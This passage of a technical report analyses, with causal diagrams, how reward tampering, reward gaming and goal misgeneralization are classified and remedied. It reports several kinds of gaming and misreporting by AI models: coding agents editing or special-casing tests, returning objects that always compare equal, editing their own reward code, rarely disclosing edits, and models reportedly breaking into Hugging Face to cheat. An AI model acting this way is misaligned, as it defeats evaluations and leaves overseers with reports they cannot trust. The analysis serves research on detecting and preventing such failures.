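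$$R_t - R^*_t = \underbrace{R(S_t;\Theta_t) - R(S_t;\Theta_1)}_{\text{change in the reward function}} + \underbrace{R(S_t;\Theta_1) - R(S_t;\Theta^*)}_{\text{error in the original}}$$

For the policy that fetches glass, the two parts are 0 and 4, so the whole gap comes from the programmer's mistake. For the policy that flips the value of rocks, the parts are 10 and 0. If a policy could also put fake diamonds in front of the camera, we would need a third part for the difference between scoring the reward input and scoring the facts.

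The first part alone can't identify tampering, because a user's correction also changes the reward function, and an agent can tamper by avoiding a correction, which leaves the reward function unchanged.

For the policy that fetches rocks from beside the wall, both parts are zero. The observed reward is accurate but low. This row doesn't distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill, so the evidence has to come from changing $\tilde S$. When the diamonds are back beside the wall, the same policy fetches them and earns 2. This shows that it can carry objects to the goal area and that it goes to the wall whatever lies there.

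### A wrong reward and a wrong goal together

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that a reward function can be wrong while the policy pursues a third goal, neither the intended one nor the rewarded one. Suppose two pieces of glass now lie beside the east wall, and the policy that trained with diamonds there fetches them. The intended reward is 0 and the observed reward is 2. The policy isn't pursuing reward, although it looks like gaming, because it would also have fetched rocks from the same place and lost 2 points.

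Correcting the value of glass would lower the observed reward from 2 to 0 without changing what this frozen policy does. Retraining it in the old levels with the corrected reward function might not help either, because those levels had no glass and always had diamonds beside the wall. The designers would have to fix the reward function and vary where the objects lie in training.

The usual definition of goal misgeneralization requires correct training feedback, so it doesn't strictly cover a policy trained on wrong rewards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) requires only that the unintended goal fit the training data, and it describes a case that combines wrong rewards with goal misgeneralization. In an experiment by Denison and colleagues, AI systems trained in environments that rewarded minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went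 on to edit their own reward code.

In the combined diagram, this case involves an error in $\Theta_1$, the path from $H$ to $\tilde A$, and the arrow from $A_t$ to $\Theta_{t+1}$. We can't tell from the diagram what the systems learned. Editing reward code would be a strange step for a system trying to please a user, but a natural one for a system that had learned to get high reward by any available means.

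### A policy that values the reading

Suppose training produces a policy that values the reward reading $R_t$ itself. Two other goals would look the same in training if the levels had no glass and no special tile. One is the score that the initial reward function would give, and the other is the score that the intended function would give. Good planners with these goals would fetch different things as the level changes:

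| What the policy values | No glass, no tile | Glass added | Glass and tile added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reading $R_t$ | Diamonds | Glass | Rocks, after flipping their value |
| The score under $\Theta_1$ | Diamonds | Glass | Glass |
| The score under $\Theta^*$ | Diamonds | Diamonds | Diamonds |

Whether the policy that values the reading has misgeneralized depends on which reward we use to judge it. It pursues the observed reward perfectly, even in new conditions, but does very badly on the intended reward. People can agree on both facts and still disagree about whether to call this misgeneralization.

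Behaviour may not reveal that a policy's goal is the reading. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a set of variables d-separates a policy's decisions from a target, the policy scores at least as high on MEG for that set as for the target. Each score uses the utility function over the relevant variables that makes it highest. With a single action, the reward input and the reward function together d-separate the action from the reading. A policy whose goal is the reading will therefore score at least as high for the input and the reward function together as for the reading. If nothing can change the reward function, it will score at least as high for the input alone.

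The theorem also applies further along the path. Suppose the policy cares only about whether its developers modify it, and its actions can affect their decision only through the reading. It will then score at least as high for the reading as for avoiding modification, so a high score can't show that it values the reading for its own sake.

### Deployment without a reward signal

Many systems receive no reward once they are deployed. $R_t$ then has no actual value, so "observed reward" has to mean what the reward would have been if the reward program had been running.

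For the policies that fetch diamonds, glass or rocks from beside the wall, we can run the training reward function on the final arrangement and get 2, 4 and −2 as before. For the policy that steps on the tile, a safely stored copy of the training reward function would give its five rocks −5, but a reward program running in the level, where the tile could change it, would have given 5. The modeller has to specify which of these programs "would have been" refers to. If no reward program is running, stepping on the tile changes no reward, though it may still show what the policy would do if one were running.

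Finding the reward that would have been given also requires knowing what input the reward function would have received. Everitt and colleagues point out in the tampering paper that one can run a reward function on any input, but it is harder to find out what input the facts of the world would have produced. If the reward came from human raters, someone has to work out what the raters would have seen and how they would have judged it.

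The calculation also assumes that a reward signal would not have changed the policy's behaviour. That holds if the policy never sees its reward. If the policy does see it, we need to add an arrow from $R_{t-1}$ to $A_t$. Scoring a run recorded without rewards may then give the wrong answer, because the policy might have acted differently with them.

A policy that learned to value the reading may still act as though something were grading it. Its model of the world would then have a utility node that the real diagram lacks. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a policy always scores zero for a utility it cannot affect, so this policy would score zero for the actual reward. To detect such a goal, we would have to score the policy against the reward it would have received.

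## How the reward boundary changes the name of a failure

The combined diagram has a node for the implemented reward function, so the modeller must decide which parts of the world that node covers. This choice sets the reward boundary, which is the line between the reward process and the environment. Moving the boundary can change how a failure is classified, from tampering to gaming, even though the agent does the same thing.

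Everitt and colleagues say that reward function tampering, as they define it, "cannot be determined in a standard MDP". An MDP doesn't specify which part of the environment to interpret as the reward function or which conditions the user was relying on, so someone has to supply both to apply the definition.

### Relabelling the tile in the gridworld

In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, stepping on a special tile flips the reward for rocks. So far, that tile has stored part of the reward function. Suppose a second modeller treats its setting as an ordinary feature of the environment, like the position of a rock. Write $X_t$ for the setting, which starts at $-1$ and becomes $+1$ after a flip, and let diamonds always be worth 1. The reward is then

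$$R'(S_t, X_t) = (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + X_t \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

This function never changes, and including $X_t$ in the state gives an ordinary MDP. The agent still steps on the tile and pushes one diamond and three rocks into the goal area, but this now counts as gaming because the agent gets a high reward from a state that a fixed function scores wrongly.

| | Tile as reward function | Tile as state |
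| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed reward | 4 | 4 |
| Intended reward | −2 | −2 |
| Gap due to a change in the reward function | 6 | 0 |
| Gap due to an error in the original | 0 | 6 |
| Name of the failure | Reward function tampering | Gaming |

The agent gets the same observations and rewards under both descriptions, so no experiment inside the gridworld could show which one is right. Both modellers agree that the policy failed, because the intended reward is −2 either way.

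They can still disagree about how to prevent the failure. The first modeller might build a TI-ignoring agent that plans with its current reward function. That function gives −1 for each rock, so the agent has no reason to flip the tile. If the second modeller builds the same kind of agent, it flips the tile, because its current reward function is $R'$, which already gives 4 to the final arrangement with the tile flipped. The second modeller would have to correct $R'$ so that rocks always count as −1, and both agents would then behave alike.

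In REALab, pushing a block counts as tampering only because Kumar and colleagues chose to store the reward in the block's position. They call tampering "tricky to define precisely", although people have clear intuitions about particular cases. Uesato and colleagues observe that an ordinary learning algorithm successfully optimises corrupted feedback as its reward. It has failed only from the point of view of the designer, who wanted something else.

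### The picture in front of the camera

For reward-input tampering, the modeller must also decide which facts matter. Suppose a robot earns reward when a camera shows a diamond in the goal area, and it holds a photograph of a diamond in front of the lens. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so the modeller must consider how its image relates to the task-relevant features, which here are the real diamonds.

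In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues loosely define this relation by how the input would change if someone intervened on such a feature. Removing the real diamond from the goal area normally changes the image. With the photograph in place, the image stays the same, so the relation has changed.

The relation also changes when a robot merely turns its head, and Everitt and colleagues give no rule for finding the "intended range of variation" beyond which a change counts as tampering. A designer might accept a robot blocking the camera's view for a second as it passes but not for an hour, and the physics of the camera doesn't determine how long the robot must block the view before it counts as tampering.

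One real case could be classed as either reward-input tampering or gaming. Dharna and colleagues describe how researchers trained a robotic claw to grasp objects, using a person's judgements of video from a single viewpoint. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Whether it held the object no longer affected what the person saw, which suggests reward-input tampering. But the robot was supposed to move the claw. If every claw position was within the intended range, the person misjudged a misleading view, and the robot was gaming. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth, which could be called either repairing the reward input or improving the judge.

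### A coding agent and its tests

Developers face the same choice when they use tests to score a coding agent. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that raised their scores by changing tests or scoring code, getting the answers used to check their work, or exploiting other loopholes. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, found such behaviour in 0.7 percent of runs of OpenAI's o3 on one large set of tasks, and in every run on one task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects cases from 2026 involving newer models, and uses "reward hacking" both for writing the expected answers into a program and for attacking the tests.

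Suppose an agent has to write a program that sorts lists. A test file contains three lists with their correct orderings, and the score is the number of tests passed. The agent's honest attempt fails the third test. The agent can raise its score from 2 to 3 by editing that test to expect whatever the program returns, or by adding a line to the program that recognises the third list and returns the expected answer. Neither change makes the program better at sorting.

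We can draw the test file as part of the environment. The reward function is then an instruction to run whatever tests are in the project and count the passes. Neither trick changes that instruction, so both are gaming, and the natural remedy is a better scoring rule, such as one that deducts points for altered tests and checks more lists.

If the test file is instead the implemented reward function $\Theta_t$, editing it is reward function tampering. The designer can respond by scoring the program with a copy of the tests made before the agent started. The copy doesn't help against special-casing, which leaves $\Theta_t$ unchanged. Special-casing works because tests on three lists don't fully define sorting, so $\Theta_1$ already differed from $\Theta^*$. Special-casing is therefore still gaming, and the designer needs better tests to prevent it.

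In a third drawing, the test file is an instrument like the camera. The reward function is a fixed rule that gives one point for each pass in a test report, and the tests link that report to whether the program can sort. Editing a test now counts as reward-input tampering. Special-casing is harder to classify. The tests still report what the program does with three lists, just as the camera still shows what is in front of it, but the third result no longer depends on whether the program can sort that list. Special-casing therefore resembles holding up the photograph, unless the modeller thinks any program the agent might write is within the intended range.

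| Test file drawn as | Editing a test | Special-casing a test | Suggested remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment state | Gaming | Gaming | A better scoring rule |
| Reward function | Reward function tampering | Gaming | Score with the original tests, and write better ones |
| Source of the reward input | Reward-input tampering | Reward-input tampering or gaming | Check the program in a way the agent can't prepare for |

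The tampering paper's other remedy for false input is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs. In one of METR's tests, o3 seemed to have the relevant belief. When asked whether the cheating plan it had just produced adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. But if a designer started rewarding the answer "yes", the model would have an incentive to lie.

As noted earlier, it is easier to run a reward function on any input than to find out what input the world would have produced. This does not settle whether to treat the tests or, as in the first drawing, the whole scoring procedure as the reward function. Anyone can run the tests on any program, and anyone can also run the whole scoring procedure on any project folder, including its tests.

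The name of a failure can also depend on whether the reward function is the text of the test file or the computation performed when it runs. In another of METR's examples, o3 returned an object that counted as equal to anything, so the check always succeeded. A program can do this without changing the test file. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) list this trick separately from modifying tests, and note that it technically complies with an instruction not to modify them. *TestJack* (2026), which covers the auditing of coding benchmarks, classifies interfering with the comparison machinery as "harness tampering". Its severity guidance rates confirmed harness tampering "critical" and confirmed special-casing only "high", so the label can affect how urgently someone responds.

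(Strictly, all three drawings describe training. As METR points out, a model receives no reward for its score on an evaluation. It may cheat there because cheating earned reward in similar training environments.)

### What the designers expected

Everitt and colleagues draw the boundary partly by asking which conditions the user was relying on. On this view, editing a test is tampering because the user expected the tests to stay unchanged. A program can check whether the tests changed by comparing the file before and after a run.

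*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) used such a check on nine programming problems with faulty tests, some of which rejected valid answers. Eight models edited the test files in 95 of 1,440 runs. Gomez counted every edit as reward hacking because that rule is unambiguous and can be fixed in advance, whereas judging outcomes depends on who checks the programs. Yet the submitted program was correct in 70 of the 95 runs. The altered tests passed a wrong program in only 10 runs, all by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

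An edit that makes a faulty test accept a valid answer brings $\Theta_t$ closer to $\Theta^*$, just as a user's correction would. It is suspect because the agent made the change without permission and usually without telling anyone. The models mentioned the edit in their submitted answers in only 3 of the 95 runs.

Researchers also don't treat every broken expectation alike. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes deleted the test files after passing the tests, probably because training had taught it to clean up its own files. They classified this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. In another run, the same model altered the testing script, and they called that reward hacking even though the program it submitted was correct by the original script.

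Designers' expectations are also rarely complete. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* notes that a task description in ordinary language doesn't list every allowed or forbidden action. A designer may realize what they expected only after an agent does something else.

### Who may change what

Designers can avoid some of that uncertainty by stating who has authority over each component. If the agent may write the program but not change the tests, editing a test is tampering and special-casing is gaming, as in the second drawing. Technical permission does not imply authority. The agents in *EvilGenie* could edit any file in their folder, but not every edit was acceptable.

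An agent's authority to edit the tests also depends on its assignment. If a programmer changes what a program is for and asks the agent to update the tests, an edit that would otherwise have been tampering is part of the job. That seems right, but it means nobody can determine the boundary from the files alone.

Instructions can also be unclear about borderline cases. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes a case in which the instructions said that the model didn't have to modify the tests, and the model created a separate test file. The paper lists this under "test-oracle tampering", although the model had not changed an existing test.

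A rule about who may change the tests is not enough to stop cheating, either. Zhong and colleagues gave models tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. All four of their prompts said not to modify the tests, yet GPT-5 cheated in up to 92 percent of one set of tasks. The rate fell to 1 percent with the strictest prompt, which also told the model to stop and report faulty tests instead of shaping its code to pass them. With that prompt, o3 still cheated at a rate of 33 percent.

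A prohibition can also cover things outside the reward process. In some of Gomez's runs, a written policy banned both editing the tests and special-casing, which means writing fixed answers into the program. The policy made special-casing unauthorised, but it did not make the program part of the reward function. Whether an action was authorised is therefore a poor guide to which component failed, though it is a good guide to whether the agent broke a rule. The policy also reduced special-casing more than test editing. Runs with fixed answers fell from 50 to 12, while runs with edited tests fell from 35 to 23.

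### Which remedy works

An engineer might prefer to name a failure by its remedy, calling it tampering if protecting a component stops it and gaming if only a better scoring rule does. Zhong and colleagues' experiments seem to support this. When they made the tests read-only and restored any altered tests before scoring, models could no longer gain by editing the tests but could still special-case them. This protection worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing.

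But when the researchers hid the tests, successful cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, although the models also did worse on the original tasks, which could be solved without cheating. If failures with the same remedy should have the same name, editing the tests and special-casing are now the same failure. Under this criterion, the name of a failure therefore depends on which remedy someone tries first.

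Researchers sometimes apply two remedies at once. In a hide-and-seek game described by Dharna and colleagues, the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the playing area and added a penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues say the case would fit equally well under flawed rewards, but they file it under weaknesses of the environment because the researchers changed both the environment and the reward. Remedies also work on failures they were not designed for. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) turns the idea of optimising the current reward function into a practical training method and applies it beyond direct tampering with rewards or sensors.

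Protecting a component can also preserve its errors. Restoring the original tests in Gomez's problems would have undone the edits, but those tests would still have rejected valid answers.

### Reporting the path instead

The remaining option is to drop the disputed name and describe how the agent's action affected its score. Editing a test affects the score through the test file, while special-casing affects it through the program. These descriptions stay the same in all three drawings because they refer to the files themselves rather than their roles. In the gridworld, the two modellers could likewise agree that the action affects the reward through the tile.

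Some researchers already classify coding failures in roughly this way. Gabor and colleagues use separate categories for fixed answers, modified testing procedures and partial solutions that happen to pass many tests. The main measure in *SpecBench* (2026) instead compares an agent's results on visible tests with its results on a second set, which shows how large a failure is but not where it occurs.

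A path doesn't show whether the result was bad. In Gomez's study, the 70 edits that came with correct programs used the same path as the 10 that hid wrong ones. Gomez therefore also reports whether each program worked, so readers who care about outcomes can do their own count. A developer learns more from the path and the outcome together than from the label "tampering" or "gaming".

The modeller's choices still matter, because a diagram with one node for the whole project folder would merge the two paths. But a reader can see that choice in the list of nodes, and couldn't see it from a label such as "gaming".

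A report of causal paths also misses attempts that could never have worked. In one of METR's tasks, models often wrote code to read the answers from a file, wrongly assuming that the answers were there. METR counted this as reward hacking because training may have instilled the habit, but said it was unclear whether the models were cheating. No path led from that code to a higher score, so classifying the case depends on what the models were trying to do.

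Describing the path is most useful when the formal label makes a serious act sound mild. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned. Reading an answer key or a scoring rule changes neither the reward function nor its input. If the models only read what they found, the tampering paper's definitions would classify their behavior as gaming, the same label that applies to a boat circling a lagoon. A description of the path would have to include the break-in to another company's computers.

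## How ambiguous or wrong diagrams mislead

Describing the path from an action to its reward helps only if the diagram has the right nodes and arrows. A modeller can apply every graphical test correctly and still reach a false conclusion if two different systems fit the same diagram or the diagram doesn't show a part that adapts. Kenton and colleagues found such problems in published safety analyses, including some by members of their own group.

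### The recommender that optimises predicted clicks

The redesigned recommender described earlier earns reward for predicted clicks instead of real ones. Everitt and colleagues draw it with these main arrows:

$$\text{original opinions} \to \text{model of opinions} \to \text{predicted clicks} \leftarrow \text{posts} \to \text{influenced opinions}$$

No arrow leaves the influenced opinions, so Everitt and colleagues concluded that the recommender would have no incentive to change them.

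Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the click model came from. In the earlier example, balanced posts earn 5 clicks. Polarising posts earn 8, but would earn only 4 if the user stayed moderate. The developers could build the click model in two ways:

- They could show people single posts, as Everitt and colleagues suggested, so that nobody's opinions shift. The recommender then chooses balanced posts.
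- They could use records of past users, whose opinions had shifted by the time they clicked. The model then predicts 5 clicks for balanced posts and 8 for polarising ones, so the recommender polarises.

Both systems fit the same diagram. To see the difference, suppose that users had always been immune to polarising posts. The single-post model would be the same as before. But the records would now show only 4 clicks for polarising posts, and a recommender trained on those predictions would switch to balanced ones. Its decision rule therefore depends on how posts change users. If $H_2$ is the influenced opinions, $U$ the predicted clicks and $D$ the choice of posts, the mechanised graph contains

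$$\tilde H_2 \to \tilde U \to \tilde D$$

Kenton and colleagues interpret this path as goal-directed influence on users, since the recommender adapts to how its posts affect them.

The theorem about control incentives is still correct. Once the click model is fixed, changing one user's opinions doesn't change that user's predicted clicks, so the formal incentive is absent in both systems. But the recommender built from records polarises users because polarised users click more, as the designers feared.

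Everitt and colleagues give their advice to use single posts only in the text, because the graph cannot show it. Farquhar and colleagues later made the safe version explicit as a preference model that the designers learn and then freeze. They note that planning with the current reward function, a remedy for tampering, works the same way. They recommend freezing only if designers can record the starting state and expect it to change little, conditions that may not hold for people who use a recommender for years.

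If the developers keep retraining the click model on users whom the recommender has already influenced, today's posts affect tomorrow's click model through an ordinary causal path. A diagram of a single round leaves this path out. A recommender that plans over several rounds could therefore have a control incentive on opinions, even if the single-round diagram shows none.

### When a missing path can be trusted

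From this case, Kenton and colleagues conclude that modellers should trust graphical incentive analysis only if no mechanism other than a decision rule has an incoming arrow. To check this, a modeller asks of each chance and utility node whether its function would be different if some other function were different. The law relating altitude to air temperature passes this test, but a click model learned from users' reactions fails because it would be different if users reacted differently.

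The mechanised games of Hammond and colleagues have this condition built in, because they allow mechanism edges only into decision rules. A modeller using them cannot draw the edge $\tilde H_2 \to \tilde U$, so they have to check for such dependencies before starting.

Kenton and colleagues say the condition is often reasonable, because causal modellers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent. That seems optimistic for systems with several learned parts. Suppose developers train a reward model on ratings from people who respond well to flattery. An agent that plans with this reward model has no incentive to change it, but the agent will still learn to flatter, which it would not have done if the raters disliked flattery. Kenton and colleagues list the reward tampering paper among the applications that the recommender case calls into question. They leave incentive analysis with dependent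 mechanisms to future work.

### The actor and the critic

Some reinforcement learning systems have two learned parts. A critic estimates the reward that each action will bring, and an actor chooses an action on the critic's advice. Kenton and colleagues model a single step. The critic outputs a list of estimates $Q$, and the actor chooses an action $A$, which affects the state $S$ and through it the reward $R$. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, $Y = Q(A)$. The critic's utility is

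$$W = -(R - Y)^2$$

which is highest when the estimate equals the reward.

In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether causal influence diagrams could be relied on for actor-critic systems. Such a system as a whole clearly tries to influence both the state and the reward. But it seems reasonable to draw the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the machinery, and then no directed path from $Q$ to $W$ passes through the state or the reward, so the diagram shows no incentive to control either.

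Suppose pressing a left button brings a reward of 2 and pressing a right button brings 5. The critic learns the estimates $(2, 5)$, and the actor presses the right button. If someone rewires the left button to bring 7, further training changes the estimates to $(7, 5)$, and the actor presses the left button. Together, the actor and critic pursue reward, even though neither has high reward as its utility. The critic scores as well for correctly predicting 2 as for correctly predicting 5, and the actor's utility is only the critic's estimate.

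| Drawing | Agents | Control incentive on state and reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critic as the only agent | 1 | None, which is wrong |
| Actor and critic as separate agents | 2 | The single-agent test doesn't apply |
| Action, state and reward only | 1 | Yes, as expected |

The discovery algorithms produce the two-agent drawing because the actor's rule and the critic's rule both adapt. This drawing is correct, but using it to find incentives would require a new definition that covers the actor and critic's joint influence. The coarser drawing, which doesn't separate the actor from the critic, is also correct, and the existing test for incentives works on it.

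Applying the rule about mechanisms would have revealed the error in the faulty drawing. That drawing treats the actor as a chance node, so the actor's mechanism should have no incoming arrow. But the actor's rule changes when the critic's does, so its mechanism does have one. Adding the critic to the coarse drawing without marking the actor as an agent made the diagram more detailed but less accurate.

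### Merging two agents, or missing one

The discovery algorithms can also make mistakes, such as merging agents that share a utility into one. Kenton and colleagues show this with an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The human and the robot each make two decisions, and the robot sees what the human has done. Because all four decisions serve the same utility, the algorithm assigns them to a single agent.

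A modeller who accepted this result could no longer ask whether the robot had misread the human, because the diagram would contain only one party. Suppose the human asks for tea or coffee by pointing left or right. The best way to point depends on how the robot interprets pointing, and the best interpretation depends on how the human points, so the mechanism edges between their decision rules form a loop. A single agent that remembered what it wanted to drink would just fetch it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a future version of the algorithm might use such loops to separate agents with a shared utility.

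The algorithm misses an agent if the agent's decision has no direct path to its own utility. Suppose a city sets a daily road toll to reduce pollution. Drivers learn the usual tolls but choose whether to drive before seeing that day's toll. The toll affects what drivers pay, and their choices affect pollution, but on any one day no path runs from the toll to pollution. The algorithm would therefore label the city's decision and its utility as chance nodes. The city still influences pollution, because a different toll rule would change drivers' habits.

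### Node types depend on which variables are present

Even when the algorithm works as intended, its labels are relative to the variables in the diagram. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer's blueprint, which determines how a thermometer is built, which in turn determines whether its readings are correct. Three modellers who include different variables get different labels:

| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
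| --- | --- | --- |
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Leaving a decision out of a diagram turns its children into decisions, and leaving out a utility turns its parents into utilities. For example, a thermometer becomes a decision if the diagram omits its blueprint, which a designer chose. The thermometer's mechanism then includes the designer's choice as well as the way builders turn a blueprint into an instrument, so it adapts when the temperature scale changes. If the diagram includes the blueprint, the mechanism covers only the building step.

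Omitting a node can also mislead a safety analysis by making a means look like a final goal. If we delete the node for clicks from the diagram of the recommender that is rewarded for real clicks, the labelling algorithm marks the user's influenced opinions as the utility. A reader might conclude that the system values extreme opinions for their own sake, although the full diagram shows that they are a means to clicks. Similarly, a reward reading will look like a system's final goal in any diagram that omits what the reading leads to.

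### Choosing the variables

No algorithm selects the variables, so Kenton and colleagues offer some advice. A diagram should include the things we are concerned about, either because an agent could use them to exert influence or because they are valuable in themselves. Each variable should also meet these conditions:

- It is clear how to measure the variable and how to set it, and the same goes for its mechanism. "User satisfaction" fails until someone says whether it means a survey answer or something else, and what it would mean to change it.
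- Its possible values are exhaustive and mutually exclusive. If a floor can only be "clean" or "dirty", the modeller has to decide where a wet floor belongs.
- It is logically independent of the other variables. "Number of clicks" and "more than five clicks" should not both be nodes, because nobody can set the first to 3 and the second to "yes".

They also warn against drawing a mechanism as an ordinary variable, as in the earlier case of the agent whose actions a human can override. They note that the level of detail may affect whether the algorithm finds any agents. For networks trained on human feedback, this depended on whether the diagram showed the network's internals or its behaviour.

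### Different drawings of a flawed reward model

Reward models for language models learn to predict human judgements, and they often give higher scores to answers that are long, flattering or full of stock phrases. In this report's terms, this is an error in the implemented reward function, which a policy can exploit. Recent papers diagram the error differently, and each diagram leads to a different repair.

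Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, study a system that solves mathematics problems by proposing several next steps and keeping those that a reward model scores highest. In one case, the reward model gave 0.973 to a step requiring a number to be at least 5 and at most −5. They draw style as a confounder, meaning a common cause of two other variables:

$$X \leftarrow Z \to Y, \qquad X \to Y$$

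$X$ is the reasoning, $Y$ its score and $Z$ features such as length or favourite phrases. The standard remedy for a confounder is backdoor adjustment, which averages the score over all values of $Z$, weighted by how common they are:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{do}(X)] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z = z]\,P(Z = z)$$

Suppose a step would score 0.9 with a stock phrase and 0.3 without it, and half of all steps contain the phrase. The adjusted score is 0.6 whether or not the step contains the phrase.

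Song and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that are mostly inactive at any one time. They looked for features whose activity differed between wrong steps with high scores and all other steps. They set those features to a range of typical values and averaged the resulting scores. Across three language models and two reward models, average accuracy rose from 57.3 to 60.2 percent on the MATH benchmark and from 77.9 to 79.5 percent on GSM8K. Editing the selected features lowered the scores of wrong but high-scoring steps by about 0.04 on average, while editing random features had almost no effect. A drop of that size is enough to change some close rankings, but a step scored at 0.973 would usually still have a very high score.

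The diagram doesn't follow the advice to keep variables logically independent, because length and phrasing are properties of a piece of reasoning and nobody can change them while holding the text fixed. Song and colleagues avoid this difficulty by editing the reward model's internal features instead of the text. Their $Y$ also stands for the step's correctness, the annotator's label and the reward model's score, which can differ, so the diagram has no separate node for the intended reward.

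Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, draws style as a mediator, a variable that lies on the path from cause to effect:

$$D \to X \to \hat Y \leftarrow U \to Y$$

Here $D$ is the response, $X$ its surface features, $\hat Y$ the reward model's estimate, $U$ the unobserved aspects of preference and $Y$ the true preference. Assigning responses at random would remove the bias if style were a common cause, but not if it is a mediator, because a long response gets a higher score even when it is randomly assigned.

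Fokoué recommends fixing this with an instrumental variable, which changes the response and affects preference only by doing so. The proposed example is a randomly assigned template that controls format independently of content. But the diagram has no directed path from the response $D$ to true preference $Y$. Read literally, it implies that the response has no effect on what people truly prefer, so there would be no effect to estimate with the instrument. A template also changes the surface features, and the instrument is not supposed to affect preference through them.

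Fokoué's simulation uses a third structure. A hidden variable, user engagement, causes both good content and long responses, while people's preferences depend only on content. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measure of content. Ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, so adding 10 units of padding raises the reward by about 5.3. A different repair, double machine learning, first removes from the other variables whatever length can predict, which brings this weight to about zero. The data are synthetic, so this shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold. In this model, a perfect measure of content would also solve the problem, because the regression gives length weight only to compensate for noise in the content measure.

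In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide the causes of a response into $W$, the intention behind the prompt, and $Z$, artefacts unrelated to the prompt, such as length. They try to strengthen the influence of $W$ on the reward rather than remove the influence of $Z$. They train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt from the response, expecting this to be easier when the response serves the prompt's intention, and use the reconstruction error as an extra signal in training the reward model.

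The decoder preferred original answers to longer or more flattering rewrites 87.7 percent of the time. It could not tell the answers people had chosen from those they had rejected, and Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the decoder adds information beyond human preferences. The table shows the resulting reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. RRM is an earlier method that adds training examples designed to cancel out artefacts.

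| Reward model | Overall, 2 billion parameters | Overall, 9 billion | Safety, 2 billion | Safety, 9 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 72.46 | 83.22 | 83.24 | 89.73 |
| RRM | 75.51 | 85.93 | 68.92 | 80.95 |
| Lu and colleagues' method | 74.54 | 86.83 | 79.05 | 88.24 |

When the larger reward model selected the best of eight answers, the win rate against GPT-4 stayed at 40.99 percent, and the length-corrected win rate rose from 48.31 to 49.94 percent. In another test, the reward model scored an on-topic answer higher than one that drifted off topic 64.2 percent of the time, up from 50 percent.

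The lower safety scores follow from the diagram. A refusal to help with something harmful looks off-topic, so a reward model that favours the prompt's intention will tend to mark it down. Lu and colleagues switch the signal off in extreme cases, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The node $W$ stands for what the user asked for, which may differ from the designers' intended objective $\Theta^*$. The decoder also measures something closer to relevance than to intention, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour answers that are on topic but false.

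In the diagram from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), the prompt and response together determine both the relevant and the irrelevant factors, and both kinds affect the predicted reward. The arrow between text and style therefore points the opposite way from the one in Song and colleagues' diagram. The paper's repair is to filter out the irrelevant factors.

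Song and colleagues assume that annotators favour certain styles, whereas the people in Fokoué's simulation don't care about length. Researchers could help decide between some of these diagrams by showing human raters two versions of an answer with the same content but different lengths. If the raters preferred the longer version, the labels would be biased, and collecting more of them in the same way would not help. If they had no preference, the reward model would be using length as a stand-in for content, and it would need a better measure of content or examples in which the longer answer is not the better one.

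### A checklist for reading a diagram

1. For every node, ask how someone would measure it and set it, and whether its value is already fixed by the definition of another node.
2. For every function that isn't a decision rule, ask what data or design process produced it. If changing another function would have changed this one, don't rely on a missing path.
3. Look for learned parts drawn as chance nodes. Either mark them as agents or use a coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent.
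4. Add what comes before each decision and after each utility, and see whether the labels change.
5. If two parties share a utility, check that the diagram still shows them as separate agents.
6. Before adopting a repair, check that the diagram contains the arrows the repair depends on, and think of an experiment that could show one of them to be wrong.
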